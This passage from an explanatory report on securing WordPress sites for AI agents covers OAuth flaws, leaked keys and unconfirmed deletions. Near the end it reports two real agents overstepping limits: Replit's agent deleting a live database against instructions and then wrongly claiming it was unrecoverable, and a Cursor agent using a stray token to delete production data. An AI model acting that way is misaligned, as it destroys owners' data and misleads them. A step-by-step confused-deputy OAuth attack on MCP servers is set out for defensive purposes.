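More flaws in AI Engine's OAuth code followed. *CVE-2026-15988*, an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in the approval step. An attacker with no account could create an administrator by getting an existing administrator to click a link. Wordfence lists another, CVE-2026-110732, dated 29 October 2026, in which open registration led to the takeover of an administrator's account in versions up to 3.8.6. The plugin has thus had published flaws at registration, approval and the tool call within six months,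 although its developer responds to reports quickly.

### When every valid token is an administrator's

Since 3.5.0, AI Engine's approval page has accepted only administrators. This fixes the privilege escalation, but it also means that every working OAuth token carries an administrator's rights, so an editor can't connect an agent that has an editor's rights. A developer can use a filter in the code to admit other users, but a comment there warns that weakening the check would bring the escalation back. The warning is fair as long as the plugin relies on a check at the entrance instead of a check in each tool.

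Even an administrator check can be too weak. One WordPress installation can host several sites, each with its own administrators, who are not allowed to edit user accounts across the whole network. AI Engine's user tools let these administrators edit accounts without permission until version 3.6.1 fixed the flaw.

Like AI Engine, *EMCP Tools 3.4.1*, a release of a plugin for the Elementor page builder, allows only administrators to approve a program, and the access token lets the program act as the administrator who approved it. The token lasts one hour, and the program renews it with a refresh token that lasts 30 days and changes at each use. These are good limits on how long a stolen token works, but they don't restrict what the agent can do during the hour.

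AI Engine's older method, the static bearer token, gives the same access with less control. In the June 2025 code, when a request carries the right token, the plugin looks up an administrator and logs the caller in as that person. The token isn't tied to its own user, so if five people at the magazine paste it into their programs, WordPress attributes everything their agents do to one administrator, who may not be among the five. When one of the five leaves, the owner has to change the token and reconnect the other four.

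With OAuth, each connection has its own token, and version 3.4.9 added a list of connected programs to the settings panel, where the owner can remove them one at a time. The panel also has an access level next to the static token. Neither feature lets the owner give an agent an editor's account.

### Application passwords have no scope of their own

An application password takes its rights from a user account. According to WordPress' *Application Passwords*, the site shows the password once, stores only a hash (a scrambled form from which nobody can practically recover the password), and lets the user revoke it without affecting other application passwords. Make WordPress' *Application Passwords*, a guide for developers integrating the feature, adds that WordPress records where each password was last used and when, to within a day, which helps owners find passwords no longer in use.

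These features are better than a static token's, but WordPress has no setting that gives an application password fewer permissions than its user. PublishPress' *Keep WordPress Safe When Using Application Passwords and AI Tools* introduces one remedy, the company's own plugin, which treats application passwords like roles.

*Mandate App Security* is another plugin of this kind. It lets an administrator limit an existing application password to chosen capabilities. The limit applies only to requests that use that password, so the user keeps all of the usual rights in the browser. The plugin can, in effect, add the scope that WordPress leaves out, but it has no effect on a tool whose developer forgot to check capabilities.

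OAuth doesn't by itself limit an agent's authority. A token with no scopes allows everything that the user may do, as an application password for the same account would. OAuth does spare the user from copying a secret into a settings file, and its tokens can expire.

### A separate account for the agent

Until WordPress has scopes, the simplest way to limit an agent is to limit the account its credential belongs to. *WordPress 7.2 Secrets API vs App Passwords and OAuth* (Dubey, 2026) recommends an application password on a dedicated low-privilege account for scripts, and OAuth through an MCP plugin for chat programs. *Agent Abilities for MCP*, a plugin built on the official adapter, supports both.

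If an agent has its own account without administrator rights, that account can't be used to install a plugin, change the site's settings or make anyone an administrator, even if the agent misunderstands an instruction, reads malicious text or has its password stolen. The site's revision history shows which edits the agent made. The owner can also cut the agent off by revoking one password, without affecting any employee's access.

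The benefit depends on the role, and WordPress's standard roles suit agents badly. The magazine wants its agent to tidy up drafts. An author's account can't edit other people's drafts. An editor's account can, but it can also delete every published article. WordPress has separate capabilities for editing other people's posts, editing published posts and deleting posts, so the owner could create a custom role that can edit anyone's drafts but not published posts. The standard administration screens have no page for creating roles, so this takes another plugin or a few lines of code.

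Sharing an agent's account also lets people do things their own accounts don't allow. If ten contributors use one agent whose account can edit everyone's drafts, each of them can have it rewrite a colleague's work, which WordPress would block if they tried it themselves. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Giving each person a separate token avoids this, but each agent then has all of its user's rights again. Scopes would solve both problems, because a token could belong to one contributor and allow only some of what that contributor may do.

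With OAuth, an owner can also give an agent administrator rights by accident, because the site ties the token to whoever is logged in when the approval page opens. If the owner creates a separate account for the agent but clicks "approve" in a browser logged in as the administrator, the agent is connected as an administrator. To prevent this, the owner needs to log in as the agent first, for example in a private window. This doesn't work with plugins that let only administrators approve, such as AI Engine.

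The account also needs its own email address and a strong login password, and somebody has to remember to delete it when the agent is no longer in use. For a site with one owner and one agent, this takes a few minutes and is worth doing.

### What the MCP specification requires of tokens

The July 2026 revision tightened the rules for tokens. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, Ayesha Dissanayaka (2026) describes it as a security-hardening pass that set firm requirements in response to earlier failures.

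Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it. Without this rule, if a hosting company ran one authorisation server for a thousand customers' sites, the owner of one site could collect the token that a visitor's program sends there and use it on any other site where the visitor has an account. A server also may not forward a token it receives to another service. If a plugin needs to call a newsletter service for the user, it must obtain a separate token from that service.

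The specification recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them. The authorisation server must check that the return address exactly matches the one the program registered, a check that AI Engine 2.8.4 lacked. A program must send the token in a request header, never in the web address. AI Engine's static token also worked in the address, at least in version 2.8.4.

The revision also deprecates open registration and keeps it only for older authorisation servers. The preferred replacement uses a web address as the program's identifier, and the program's maker publishes its name and return addresses there. The site can fetch that page and see which domain hosts it. Anyone can publish such a page, so the user's approval is still necessary. The method also protects programs on a user's own computer only weakly, because a malicious program there can use a well-known program's identifier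 and receive the code meant for that program. The specification therefore calls for authorisation servers to show the return address clearly on the approval page.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* has a long account of one confused-deputy attack, on servers that connect agents to an outside service. It works as follows, if the outside service is a newsletter provider:

- The MCP server registers with the newsletter provider once and uses that single identifier for all of its users' programs.
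- A site owner approves the MCP server at the provider, which stores a cookie in the owner's browser so that it needn't request approval again.
- An attacker registers his own program with the MCP server, with a return address that he controls, and sends the owner a link.
- The owner clicks. The provider recognises the cookie and skips its consent page, and the MCP server sends a code to the attacker's address.
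- The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the newsletter account as the owner.

The owner approved the MCP server but not the attacker's program. The required fix is for the MCP server to show its own consent page before the provider's, naming the program, the rights it requests and its return address. The server must also record approvals separately for each program. Most of the plugins in this section only give access to the site they run on, so the full attack doesn't apply to them. It applies to a service that links agents to many sites or accounts through one registration.

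The same guidance recommends that tokens start with a minimal scope. At the magazine, the agent's first token might allow only reading. When the agent tried to edit a post, the site would refuse and name the required scope, and the client program would send the user back to the approval page. But if a badly configured server refuses without naming a scope, the program requests every scope the server advertises, so a server that advertises all its scopes will tend to issue tokens that carry all of them.

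The guidance also lists a mistake similar to AI Engine's, treating a token's scopes as sufficient without any authorisation check on the server. Even a plugin that follows every rule for issuing and validating tokens must still check that the user's capabilities allow the action, because the specification doesn't cover WordPress's roles.

### OAuth in WordPress 7.3

If WordPress had its own OAuth code, plugins wouldn't each have to write theirs. Jason Adams proposed this in "WordPress for the Agentic Web", published on the WordPress AI team's blog on 28 October 2026. Dubey describes the proposal in detail.

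In the proposal, a user tells an agent, "I want you to help me with my example.com site". The agent recognises a WordPress site and gives the user a link. Once the user signs in and approves, the agent has access. At present, the user has to install and configure the adapter, make sure useful abilities exist, and create an application password, which Adams hopes they don't paste to their agent in plaintext. He considers this process unworkable for most WordPress users.

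The plan has four parts: the MCP Adapter, a basic set of abilities, OAuth, and a single experience that joins them. During the 7.2 cycle, contributors would map the OAuth flows, the architecture and the security questions. The aim for 7.3 is to implement OAuth in WordPress itself and let owners manage and revoke what they have approved. Adams wants it developed with the wider core team because programs that use the REST API could also benefit.

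These goals, which Adams calls ambitious, are not commitments. Inclusion depends on technical readiness, security and the usual review. He expects audits that include AI models specialised in security. The plan also links safe storage of tokens to the Secrets API, which has since been dropped from 7.2.

A shared implementation would help most with registration, approval and issuing tokens, where MountDev's plugin and AI Copilot failed. The core team's case for shared abilities applies here too, although a mistake in shared OAuth code would affect every site that used it. A fault like AI Engine's in 3.4.9 could still occur, because a plugin would receive the correct user from WordPress but could fail to check what that user may do. Tokens would also still carry all of their users' rights unless the core team added scopes. For now, Dubey advises plugin authors to register their actions as abilities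 with tight permission callbacks and to stop relying on application passwords for agent logins.

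## Leaked tokens, passwords and API keys

Anyone who gets a copy of a credential can use its rights, however narrow they are. A WordPress site that works with AI depends on application passwords, OAuth tokens and static bearer tokens to give agents access to the site, and on API keys to use other companies' services, such as the AI model a plugin calls or email delivery.

A site can protect its application passwords better than its API keys. WordPress only has to check whether the password an agent presents is correct, so it stores a hash instead of the password. The site has to send an API key to the provider with every request, so it must be able to recover the original. Someone who steals a copy of the database therefore can't practically use the application passwords in it, but can use any unencrypted API keys.

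### AI Engine: a token in a public list

In October 2025, an optional AI Engine feature called "No-Auth URL" made the plugin's static bearer token public on some sites. Anyone who presents this token gets an administrator's rights. Client programs normally send it in a request header, separate from the web address. With the option on, the plugin also accepted requests at addresses that contained the token, so a program needed only the address. Services that share documents by secret link use the same method, which is secure as long as the address stays secret.

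WordPress, however, publishes an index of its REST API addresses so that programs can find out what a site offers. Anyone can open it without logging in. The index includes every address that a plugin registers unless the developer excludes it. Jordy Meow, AI Engine's developer, did not exclude the addresses that contained the token, so anyone who opened the index could read the token.

CVE-2025-11749, a flaw in the WordPress plugin AI Engine, leaked a token that a stranger could use to call the tool for editing users and become an administrator. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and says it affects all versions up to 3.1.3. Only sites whose owner had switched on No-Auth URL, which is off by default, were at serious risk, and Wordfence doesn't estimate how many there were.

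Security researcher Emiliano Versini reported the flaw on 4 October, one day after it entered the code. Wordfence confirmed it and told Meow ten days later, and he released version 3.1.4 on 19 October. On a site with the option on, the index could have shown the token for about sixteen days, or longer if the owner was slow to update.

Meow's fix was one line that tells WordPress to leave an address out of the index. He added it in the three places where the plugin registered an address containing the token. This stops the leak, but anyone who had already read the index could have saved the token, including search engines and scanners that visit sites automatically. Version 3.1.4 still compares requests with the same stored token, so a copy that worked on 3.1.3 still works after the update.

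Turning off No-Auth URL doesn't stop someone who has the token. In the code that Wordfence published, the plugin has a single static token, which also opens the ordinary endpoint when sent in a header. The owner has to replace the token in the plugin's settings, which invalidates every copy, and then give the new one to each connected program. Since a thief may already have used the old token to create an account, the owner should also look for administrators and plugins that nobody on the staff added.

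Meow could have made the update replace the token automatically. That would have disconnected agents until their owners pasted in the new token, but it would have protected owners who never read the advisory. If a site updated automatically and its owner did nothing more, it now runs the corrected code but still uses a token that strangers may know.

A token in a web address can also leak through the server's access log, which usually records the address of every request. Anyone who can read the log can then read the token. This is a good reason to follow the MCP specification's rule that tokens be sent only in a header.

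### Settings files, repositories and chats

The agent's side of the connection has its own copy of the secret. In the usual setup for the MCP Adapter, the application password is stored in plain text in the settings file on the user's computer, so WordPress's hashing doesn't protect it.

Some of these files end up on the public internet, often because a developer uploads a whole project folder, including the settings file. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on the hosting service GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files there in 2025. At least 2,117 of them were valid, but GitGuardian can't test every type of secret. The 24,008 were under 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets it found on public GitHub that year, though MCP was only in its first full year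 of use.

According to the GitGuardian page for the report, the most common valid secrets in these files were Google API keys, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL database addresses that included the login, at 14%. The next three were keys for web search and retrieval services. No WordPress credential is in the top five, though this may partly reflect the method. An application password is a string of random letters and digits that doesn't identify WordPress, and the only way to test one is to log in to somebody's site. So the figures measure how carelessly people treat MCP settings files in general, but can't give a rate for WordPress.

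GitGuardian blames the documentation for much of this. Popular setup guides tell users to put keys directly into their configuration file, as the WordPress Developer Blog's sample settings do with an application password. The directory site mcp.so lets developers submit an example configuration for each MCP server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) ran a credential-detection program over these examples and found a GitHub token that still worked. The paper notes that mcp.so supplies a template with a place for such a token. A developer could easily paste in a working file without first removing the token.

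Some developers of MCP servers leave their own secrets in the code they distribute. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a server for working with Excel that contained a readable key for Google's Gemini models, so everyone who downloaded the server got the key. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) used a program to trace sensitive values through the code of 10,655 MCP servers to places where they could leak. It found leaks, including bearer tokens and unencrypted login details, in servers written in every programming language it covered.

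Deleting a secret from one file may leave copies elsewhere on the machine. In late 2025, the malware Shai-Hulud 2 spread through JavaScript packages and collected credentials from the machines it reached. GitGuardian analysed the data taken from 6,943 of them and found that each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build output and tool caches. Most of the machines were automated build servers, so a magazine editor's laptop probably holds fewer copies, though it may well hold more than one.

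Credentials also leak through chats. A user who can't get the connection to work may paste the application password into the conversation and ask the agent to fix the problem. The model doesn't need the password, because the client program attaches it to each request after the model has chosen a tool. The pasted password goes to the AI provider with the rest of the conversation, stays in the chat history, and may appear in the input of a later tool call.

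People also send each other passwords when something breaks and someone needs access quickly. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began entirely outside code repositories, in programs such as Slack and Jira.

OAuth avoids much of this where a plugin supports it. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes client-side credentials as the safest option in theory, provided they are OAuth tokens that the client fetches as needed and stores securely. A user who needs application passwords can at least create a separate one for each program on each computer, so that if a laptop is lost, only its passwords need revoking.

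### Connectors: one key for the whole site

WordPress 7.0 has a Connectors screen where an administrator enters an AI provider's key once and makes it available to every plugin on the site (webhosting.today, *WordPress 7.0 Ships AI Connectors*, 2026). The owner doesn't have to paste the same key into each plugin or replace it in each one later. But every site that uses the feature also has a key in a known place, and using that key costs money.

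In *Changeset 61985* (jorgefilipecosta, 2026), WordPress looks for an API key first in an environment variable, which is a value the server gives the program when it runs. It then looks for a constant, which is a value written into one of the site's PHP files, and finally checks the database. A key that an administrator types into the Connectors screen is stored unencrypted in the database, in the same table as the site's tagline.

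The screen shows only dots and the key's last four characters, but this masking does not change the stored key. Delicious Brains' *Environment Variables vs. Database* warns readers not to mistake masking for encryption.

The masking also had gaps. A little-known administration page that lists all the site's settings read the database directly and so showed the keys in full. jorgefilipecosta reported and fixed this in *Options* before 7.0 came out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Security Researcher*, a user found after the release that the browser's autofill suggested previously entered keys in readable text, which somebody sharing their screen could easily reveal.

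WordPress plugins can read API keys unmasked. In an early version of the code, the ordinary function for reading a setting returned the masked key, but a March 2026 change moved the masking to the REST API's responses. The change did little to weaken security, because any plugin could already have removed the mask before reading the setting.

### What encryption would protect

In early March 2026, before the release, core developer gziolo used the ticket *Security audit for API key storage on the Connectors screen* to propose evaluating encryption for the keys. The ticket also raises the question of whether WordPress is protecting the keys from other administrators, people with database access, or plugins that read settings.

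Encryption helps most against an attacker who can read only the database. A plugin with an SQL injection flaw lets an attacker run database queries. A developer may leave a database backup in a public folder, or copy the live site to a poorly protected test site. In each case the attacker would get an encrypted key but not the value needed to decrypt it, which would be in a file on the server.

Encryption helps much less against anyone who can run code on the site. WordPress has to decrypt the key to use it, and plugin code runs in the same program, so a malicious plugin can decrypt it too. Felix Arntz, posting as flixos90 on 4 March, made this objection and thought it was fair to ship 7.0 without encryption. His argument also applies to administrators, since they can install plugins.

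He is right about malicious plugins, but that doesn't justify leaving the keys readable to everyone else. SQL injection and stray backups are ordinary accidents that can expose the keys without any code running on the site. The stronger argument against encrypting the keys in 7.0 was that a site could lose the means to decrypt them.

WordPress could encrypt data with the random secret values it already keeps in its main configuration file, wp-config.php, and uses for logins. But owners can change these values, and commonly do after a break-in because it logs everyone out. John Blackbourn, another core developer, pointed out on the ticket that anything encrypted with them would then become unreadable. The same would happen if an owner moved the database to a server with a different configuration file.

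An earlier discussion in the WordPress issue tracker reached the same conclusion, with Google's Site Kit plugin as an example. Site Kit encrypts its credentials with a dedicated value if the owner has set one. Otherwise it uses one of the login values, which risks losing the data.

The harm caused by a secret becoming unreadable depends on the secret. An owner who loses an AI key this way can create another at the provider in a few minutes. Eric Mann, a developer who joined the discussion, had encountered the problem through the Two Factor plugin, which has to store the values behind its users' one-time login codes. If those values became unreadable, the codes would stop working. A general encryption feature has to be safe for both kinds of secret.

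Blackbourn suggested encrypting nothing by default and letting site owners and hosts connect their own key or secret store. Arntz thought WordPress would at least need a new, separate encryption value that owners must never change, and that it was far too late in the release cycle to introduce one. So WordPress 7.0 shipped with readable keys. On 30 June, the project's separate AI plugin began offering encryption of the Connectors keys as an optional experiment. If the owner deactivates the plugin, it writes the keys back in readable form so that the site's AI features keep working.

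### An administrator can silently swap a key

While testing the second release candidate of 7.0, a contributor called dpknauss found that it is also easy to replace a key without anyone noticing. Any account with permission to change the site's settings can do it, either on the screen or through the REST API.

Suppose a disgruntled administrator at the magazine swaps the company's key for one from his own account with the same provider, then puts the old key back a week later. During that week, the site's AI features work as before, and its requests still go to the provider's servers. But the requests are made through his account, so he may be able to read the text that staff send to the model, depending on what the provider logs.

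WordPress checks a new key by trying it with the provider, but an attacker's own key passes because it is valid. If the key is invalid, WordPress clears the setting but still returns a success response through the REST API.

WordPress asks for confirmation when somebody changes the site's administrative email address, and it notifies users when their password changes. For connector keys, however, dpknauss found no notification, no dedicated event that a logging plugin could record, and no capability narrower than the general right to change settings. The suggested remedies were to add all three and to store a fingerprint of each key, so that an owner could see that it had changed. As of autumn 2026, the ticket was still open, with no release assigned.

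The same gap matters if an agent's credential leaks, because a thief with an administrator's application password could replace the key from anywhere, without logging in through a browser. An owner can close most of the gap by setting the key in an environment variable or a constant, which makes WordPress ignore any key stored in the database.

### Two plugins that showed their keys

Plugins that store their own keys have leaked them through the same missing permission checks that let callers run tools they shouldn't. All in One SEO, a search-optimisation plugin with more than 3 million installations, uses one site-wide access token for its AI features. Search Engine Journal's *All In One SEO WordPress Vulnerability Affects Over 3 Million Sites* describes a REST API endpoint that reports how many AI credits the site has left. The plugin didn't check the caller's capabilities properly, and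 the response included the token, so any contributor could copy it.

A contributor with the token could generate text at the site's expense or use up its credits. The flaw affects versions up to 4.9.2 and is fixed in 4.9.3. A proper capability check would have kept contributors out, but the address also should not have returned the token, since nobody needs it to see a balance. If the address had returned only the balance, the missing check would have exposed only trivial information. As with AI Engine, updating does not invalidate a token that a contributor has already copied.

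Attackers didn't need an account to exploit a flaw in Gravity SMTP, a plugin that sends a site's email through outside services. The plugin had a REST API endpoint meant for testing, and its permission callback always returned true. According to Wordfence's *Attackers Actively Exploiting Sensitive Information Exposure Vulnerability in Gravity SMTP Plugin* (2026), anyone could use the endpoint to get the plugin's full system report, about 365 kilobytes of data. The report contained the API keys and OAuth tokens for the site's email services, such as Amazon SES, Google and Zoho. It also listed every active plugin with its version, which would help an attacker look for other known flaws.

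With those keys, an attacker can send email through the site's own account, which its readers have good reason to trust. The plugin's developer fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-4020, in version 2.1.5, released on 17 March 2026. Wordfence published the flaw on 30 March.

Wordfence scored the Gravity SMTP leak 5.3 out of 10, below the level at which the company writes a firewall rule. It wrote one on 5 May, after reports of attacks, which grew to several million attempts a day in June. The AI Engine leak, which also exposed a secret to visitors who weren't logged in, had scored 9.8. The scores seem to differ because AI Engine's token gave control of the site, whereas Gravity SMTP's keys gave access to accounts elsewhere, which counts for little in the scoring. An owner who put off "medium" updates would have delayed this one despite the attacks.

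Reading the report changed nothing on the site, so the only trace of an attack may be a line in the server's access log. Wordfence therefore tells anyone who ran a vulnerable version with an outside email service to assume the keys leaked and replace them.

### Will AI keys attract thieves?

Around the release of WordPress 7.0, Oliver Sild, founder of the WordPress security company Patchstack, predicted an "absolute rush" of hackers stealing AI keys from WordPress sites. He reasoned that the keys are valuable because a thief can use them to run scams or write malware and leave the owner with the bill. At 2025 prices, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $10 per million output tokens (here, fragments of words), and an automated script could run up hundreds or thousands of dollars in charges. An AI key gives thieves something to steal from small sites with no customer data, which used to have little of value.

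Matt Mullenweg, co-founder of WordPress, replied that the vast majority of WordPress sites are secure. He has run some for over 20 years without a break-in.

These claims are compatible, because Sild was predicting what attackers would try and Mullenweg was describing how often they succeed. Sild's prediction doesn't depend on many sites using Connectors. Pantheon's *Why You Shouldn't Store LLM API keys in WordPress Database* quotes him arguing that attackers can't know whether a site has a key until they break in, so they will try every site. Mullenweg's experience is weak evidence against that argument, because for most of those 20 years the sites held no AI keys, and a co-founder of WordPress is presumably better than most owners at keeping a site safe.

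When Sild spoke, there was little evidence that thieves were taking AI keys from WordPress sites in particular. The most striking case in the discussion was a small Japanese company that faced a $128,000 bill after somebody misused its Gemini keys. The story came from a Reddit post, and Pantheon's account doesn't connect it with WordPress. Patchstack sells protection against such attacks, and Pantheon, a hosting company, sells key storage, so both benefit from the alarm. The Gravity SMTP attacks do support Sild's general point, because attackers scanned WordPress sites in bulk for a flaw that was useful mainly for stealing keys to other services.

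In the same discussion, Steve Jones of Equalize Digital suggested that WordPress add finer permissions to control which plugins can use a given credential. Sild thought this would take a major redesign, because a flaw in one plugin can compromise the whole site. Brian Coords, a developer advocate at WooCommerce, noted that even if WordPress hid the key completely, malicious code on the site could still make AI requests through it.

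Hiding the key would still help. Code that runs on the site can spend the owner's money only until the owner removes the code, but a thief who has copied the key can use it from any computer, even after the owner cleans up the site.

### The Secrets API: planned for 7.2, then withdrawn

Eric Mann proposed a general solution in Make WordPress Core's *Proposal* (25 August 2026). He argued that plugins stored keys in readable form because WordPress gave them nowhere else to put them, so the keys ended up in every backup and copy of the site. Some plugins had written their own encryption, and each implementation needed its own security review. Owners also could not find out which credentials a site held, which code used them, or when they had last been replaced.

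The Secrets API would have encrypted each credential with a key kept outside the database, in wp-config.php. This was the separate value Arntz had said WordPress would need. A hosting company could also substitute its own secret store. The feature stayed off on any site without such a key, according to Make WordPress Hosting's *Call to test* (2026), which asked hosts to add one to every new site. A screen for managing credentials would have to wait for version 7.3.

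The Secrets API reached the beta versions of WordPress 7.2 and drew objections as soon as Mann published his developer note on 11 November. According to Digital Matters' *WordPress 7.2 Secrets API Removed* (2026), Ryan McCue argued that the design mixed up secrets supplied by a hosting platform with data that WordPress manages itself. He thought WordPress should read platform secrets but never write them, and that plugins would soon depend on the wrong design if it shipped. He also doubted that the encryption added anything on a server that already encrypts its database.

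Mann, quoted in Search Engine Journal, explains that encrypting a server's disk protects against theft of the disk, but the database decrypts its contents for any query it accepts. Disk encryption wouldn't stop someone from reading the keys through SQL injection or in an exported copy of the database.

Mullenweg, who leads the 7.2 release, sided with McCue. He added that it was a bad time for WordPress to make itself a target for such sensitive material. That sounds closer to Sild's view than Mullenweg's earlier reply did. But withdrawing the API removed no keys from sites, and Mann objected that they would remain undefended for another cycle.

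Another core developer, Peter Wilson, then found that the API had its own capabilities for managing secrets but never checked them when storing one. This may have been partly convention, since WordPress's internal functions often leave such checks to the code that calls them. But a plugin author who saw a capability named "manage secrets" would reasonably have assumed that the API enforced it. Mann accepted that the API needed more time and said he would like to aim for 7.3. WordPress removed the API on 17 November.

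The TecAdmin review of the fourth release candidate confirms that WordPress 7.2 doesn't include the API. The Connectors screen never used it. In a comment on the Connectors ticket that autumn, Mann had written only that the keys "could move" to the API in a small follow-up once it was in place.

Version 1.5.0 of the AI plugin, released on 29 October, includes its own copy of the API and uses it to encrypt the AI keys, but the site owner has to turn this experiment on. On every other site, a key typed into the Connectors screen remains readable in the database.

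Owners can keep the key out of database exports without waiting for 7.3 by putting it in an environment variable or in wp-config.php. Pantheon goes further and recommends having the site fetch the key from the host's secure store, but concedes that code running on the site could fetch it too. Owners can also give each site its own key and, where the provider allows it, set a spending limit on each key so that a thief can't run up an unlimited bill.

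### Replacing a secret that has leaked

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found on public GitHub in 2022 and that had worked at the time. More than 64% still worked, compared with 77% of those it found in 2025. The small difference suggests that a leaked secret that isn't replaced soon is unlikely to be replaced later.

GitLab, a code-hosting company that sells a tool for handling leaked secrets, gives a believable account of what goes wrong after a leak. Revoking a secret breaks whatever depends on it, so people put it off. If someone does revoke it at once, an automated build may fail, and in the rush to fix it they may paste the replacement into a less secure setting. The replacement can also leak when someone posts it in a chat for a colleague to set up.

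Suppose a developer left a backup of the magazine's database in a public folder for a month. The steps the owner has to take depend on what the backup contains.

| Secret | Can a thief use it? | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Application passwords | Not practically, because WordPress stores only hashes | Revoke them as a precaution |
| AI Engine's static token | Probably, because the plugin needs the readable token to build its No-Auth addresses | Replace it in the plugin's settings and reconnect each program |
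| AI key from the Connectors screen | Yes, unless the AI plugin encrypted it | Create a new key at the provider, enter it on the site, and delete the old key at the provider |
| Email service key | Yes, unless the email plugin encrypts it | Replace it at the email service in the same way |
| AI key in an environment variable | No, because it isn't in the database | Nothing |

The AI Engine token gives control of the whole site, so the owner should replace it immediately, even if agents stop working for an afternoon. With the AI and email keys, the owner can avoid any interruption by creating the new key first and deleting the old one a few minutes later. Removing the old key from the Connectors screen isn't enough, because the provider will accept it from anyone until the owner deletes it in their account with the provider.

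## Deletions and overwrites without confirmation

An agent can hold a properly issued credential, act for the right user, pass every permission check and still delete the wrong thing. Suppose an editor at the magazine asks the agent to clear out the drafts that nobody has touched since the end of 2024, of which there are 12. The agent searches for posts last changed before 1 January 2025 but doesn't limit the search to drafts. The search returns 60 posts, including 48 published articles, and the agent deletes all 60.

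The damage from an unconfirmed deletion depends on what WordPress keeps afterward. Software can prevent such deletions by making the agent wait for a person to confirm them.

### What WordPress can undo

WordPress keeps a copy after some destructive actions and not after others. These are its defaults, which a host or a plugin can change:

| Action | What WordPress keeps | The way back |
|---|---|---|
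| Delete a post or page | The whole post, in the trash for 30 days | Restore it; it returns as a draft |
| Delete a post and skip the trash | Nothing, not even its revisions | A backup |
| Delete an image or other media file | Nothing; the file leaves the server | A backup, or uploading it again |
| Delete a category or tag | The posts, which lose the category or tag | Create it again and reassign the posts by hand |
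| Delete a user | Nothing of the account | Create a new account |
| Rewrite a post's title, text or excerpt | The earlier version, as a revision | Restore the revision |
| Change a setting | Nothing | Knowing the old value |

Plugins delete content through code, which can bypass the trash in ways that users don't see in the dashboard. WordPress's internal function for deleting a post, `wp_delete_post`, moves posts and pages to the trash unless the calling code overrides this, but it permanently deletes custom types of content, such as events and recipes.

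The function also permanently deletes any post already in the trash. If an agent sends a deletion, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent tries again, the first call moves the post to the trash and the second permanently deletes it. A plugin author can avoid this by calling WordPress's separate trash function, which fails if the post is already in the trash.

WordPress's function for deleting a user has an optional input for who should inherit the user's content. The dashboard asks about this when the user has any content, and the REST API requires an answer, but a plugin can leave it out, in which case WordPress deletes the content along with the account. Posts and pages go to the trash, but uploaded images are deleted permanently, so removing a former author's account could take photographs out of colleagues' articles.

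WordPress revisions save a post's title, text and excerpt, and WordPress keeps every revision unless the site owner sets a limit. Revisions don't save categories or the featured image, and they usually leave out custom fields, where shop plugins store prices and search plugins store the descriptions that appear in Google. If an agent rewrites 400 of these descriptions, the originals may be unrecoverable. The *WordPress.com MCP tools reference*, which lists what agents can do on the hosted service, classes updates as only partly reversible because previous values are lost.

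WordPress.com's documentation is inconsistent about deleted media. The tools reference and the March 2026 announcement both say it goes to the trash, but the support guide *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents* lists its deletion as permanent, along with that of categories and tags. The guide is safer to rely on, since WordPress deletes media permanently by default. *WordPress MCP tools*, the equivalent list from WordPress VIP, Automattic's service for large customers, warns that deleting media may fail on hosts without trash support and may break posts that use the image. It also lists navigation menu items as having no trash.

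### Two deleted databases

The two best-known accidents of this kind happened to companies' databases, and neither involved a CMS.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a service for making software by chat. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

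In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, according to its founder, Jer Crane. A single request to the hosting provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same storage volume. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. Railway later recovered the data.

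Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in a conversation, so nothing outside the model enforced it. Replit responded by putting the live data out of reach of mistakes made during development, and a WordPress owner can do much the same by letting the agent work on a copy of the site. PocketOS had backups, but anyone who could delete the data could also delete the backups. A WordPress site has the same weakness if its backup plugin stores archives on the same server and the agent has a tool that can delete files.

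### Labels that describe an action

MCP tools can carry labels, called annotations, that tell a client program what effects to expect. A "read-only" tool changes nothing. A "destructive" tool may delete or overwrite things rather than only add them. An "idempotent" tool has no further effect when run again with the same inputs, so a client can safely retry it. An "open world" tool reaches outside its own system, as a web search does. WordPress's abilities have the same labels except for open world.

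By default, MCP treats a tool without labels as one that changes data, may destroy it, isn't safe to repeat, and interacts with external systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The PHP reference from WordPress gives the same cautious defaults, with "destructive" set to true, but the code in WordPress' *class WP_Ability {}* sets all three labels to null. The reference probably describes an older version, since galatanovidiu's *Adapt abilities-api annotations format to comply with MCP ToolAnnotations specification* quotes earlier code in which "read-only" was false by default. A developer who trusts the reference may leave the "destructive" label off a deletion ability, believing that WordPress sets it to true. A program that warns only when the label is true would then give no warning.

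Developers also set the labels wrongly. WordPress's example of an ability that changes any setting has "destructive" set to false. WordPress defines that value as meaning that the ability only adds things, but this one overwrites the old value. In the WordPress theme Astra, abilities inherit their labels from a base class that marks them all, including those that write, as non-destructive and idempotent unless a developer overrides it. This is harmless for a tool that only adds or reads, but the same labels on a deletion tool built on `wp_delete_post` could lead an agent to retry a call and permanently delete a post that the first call had only moved to the trash.

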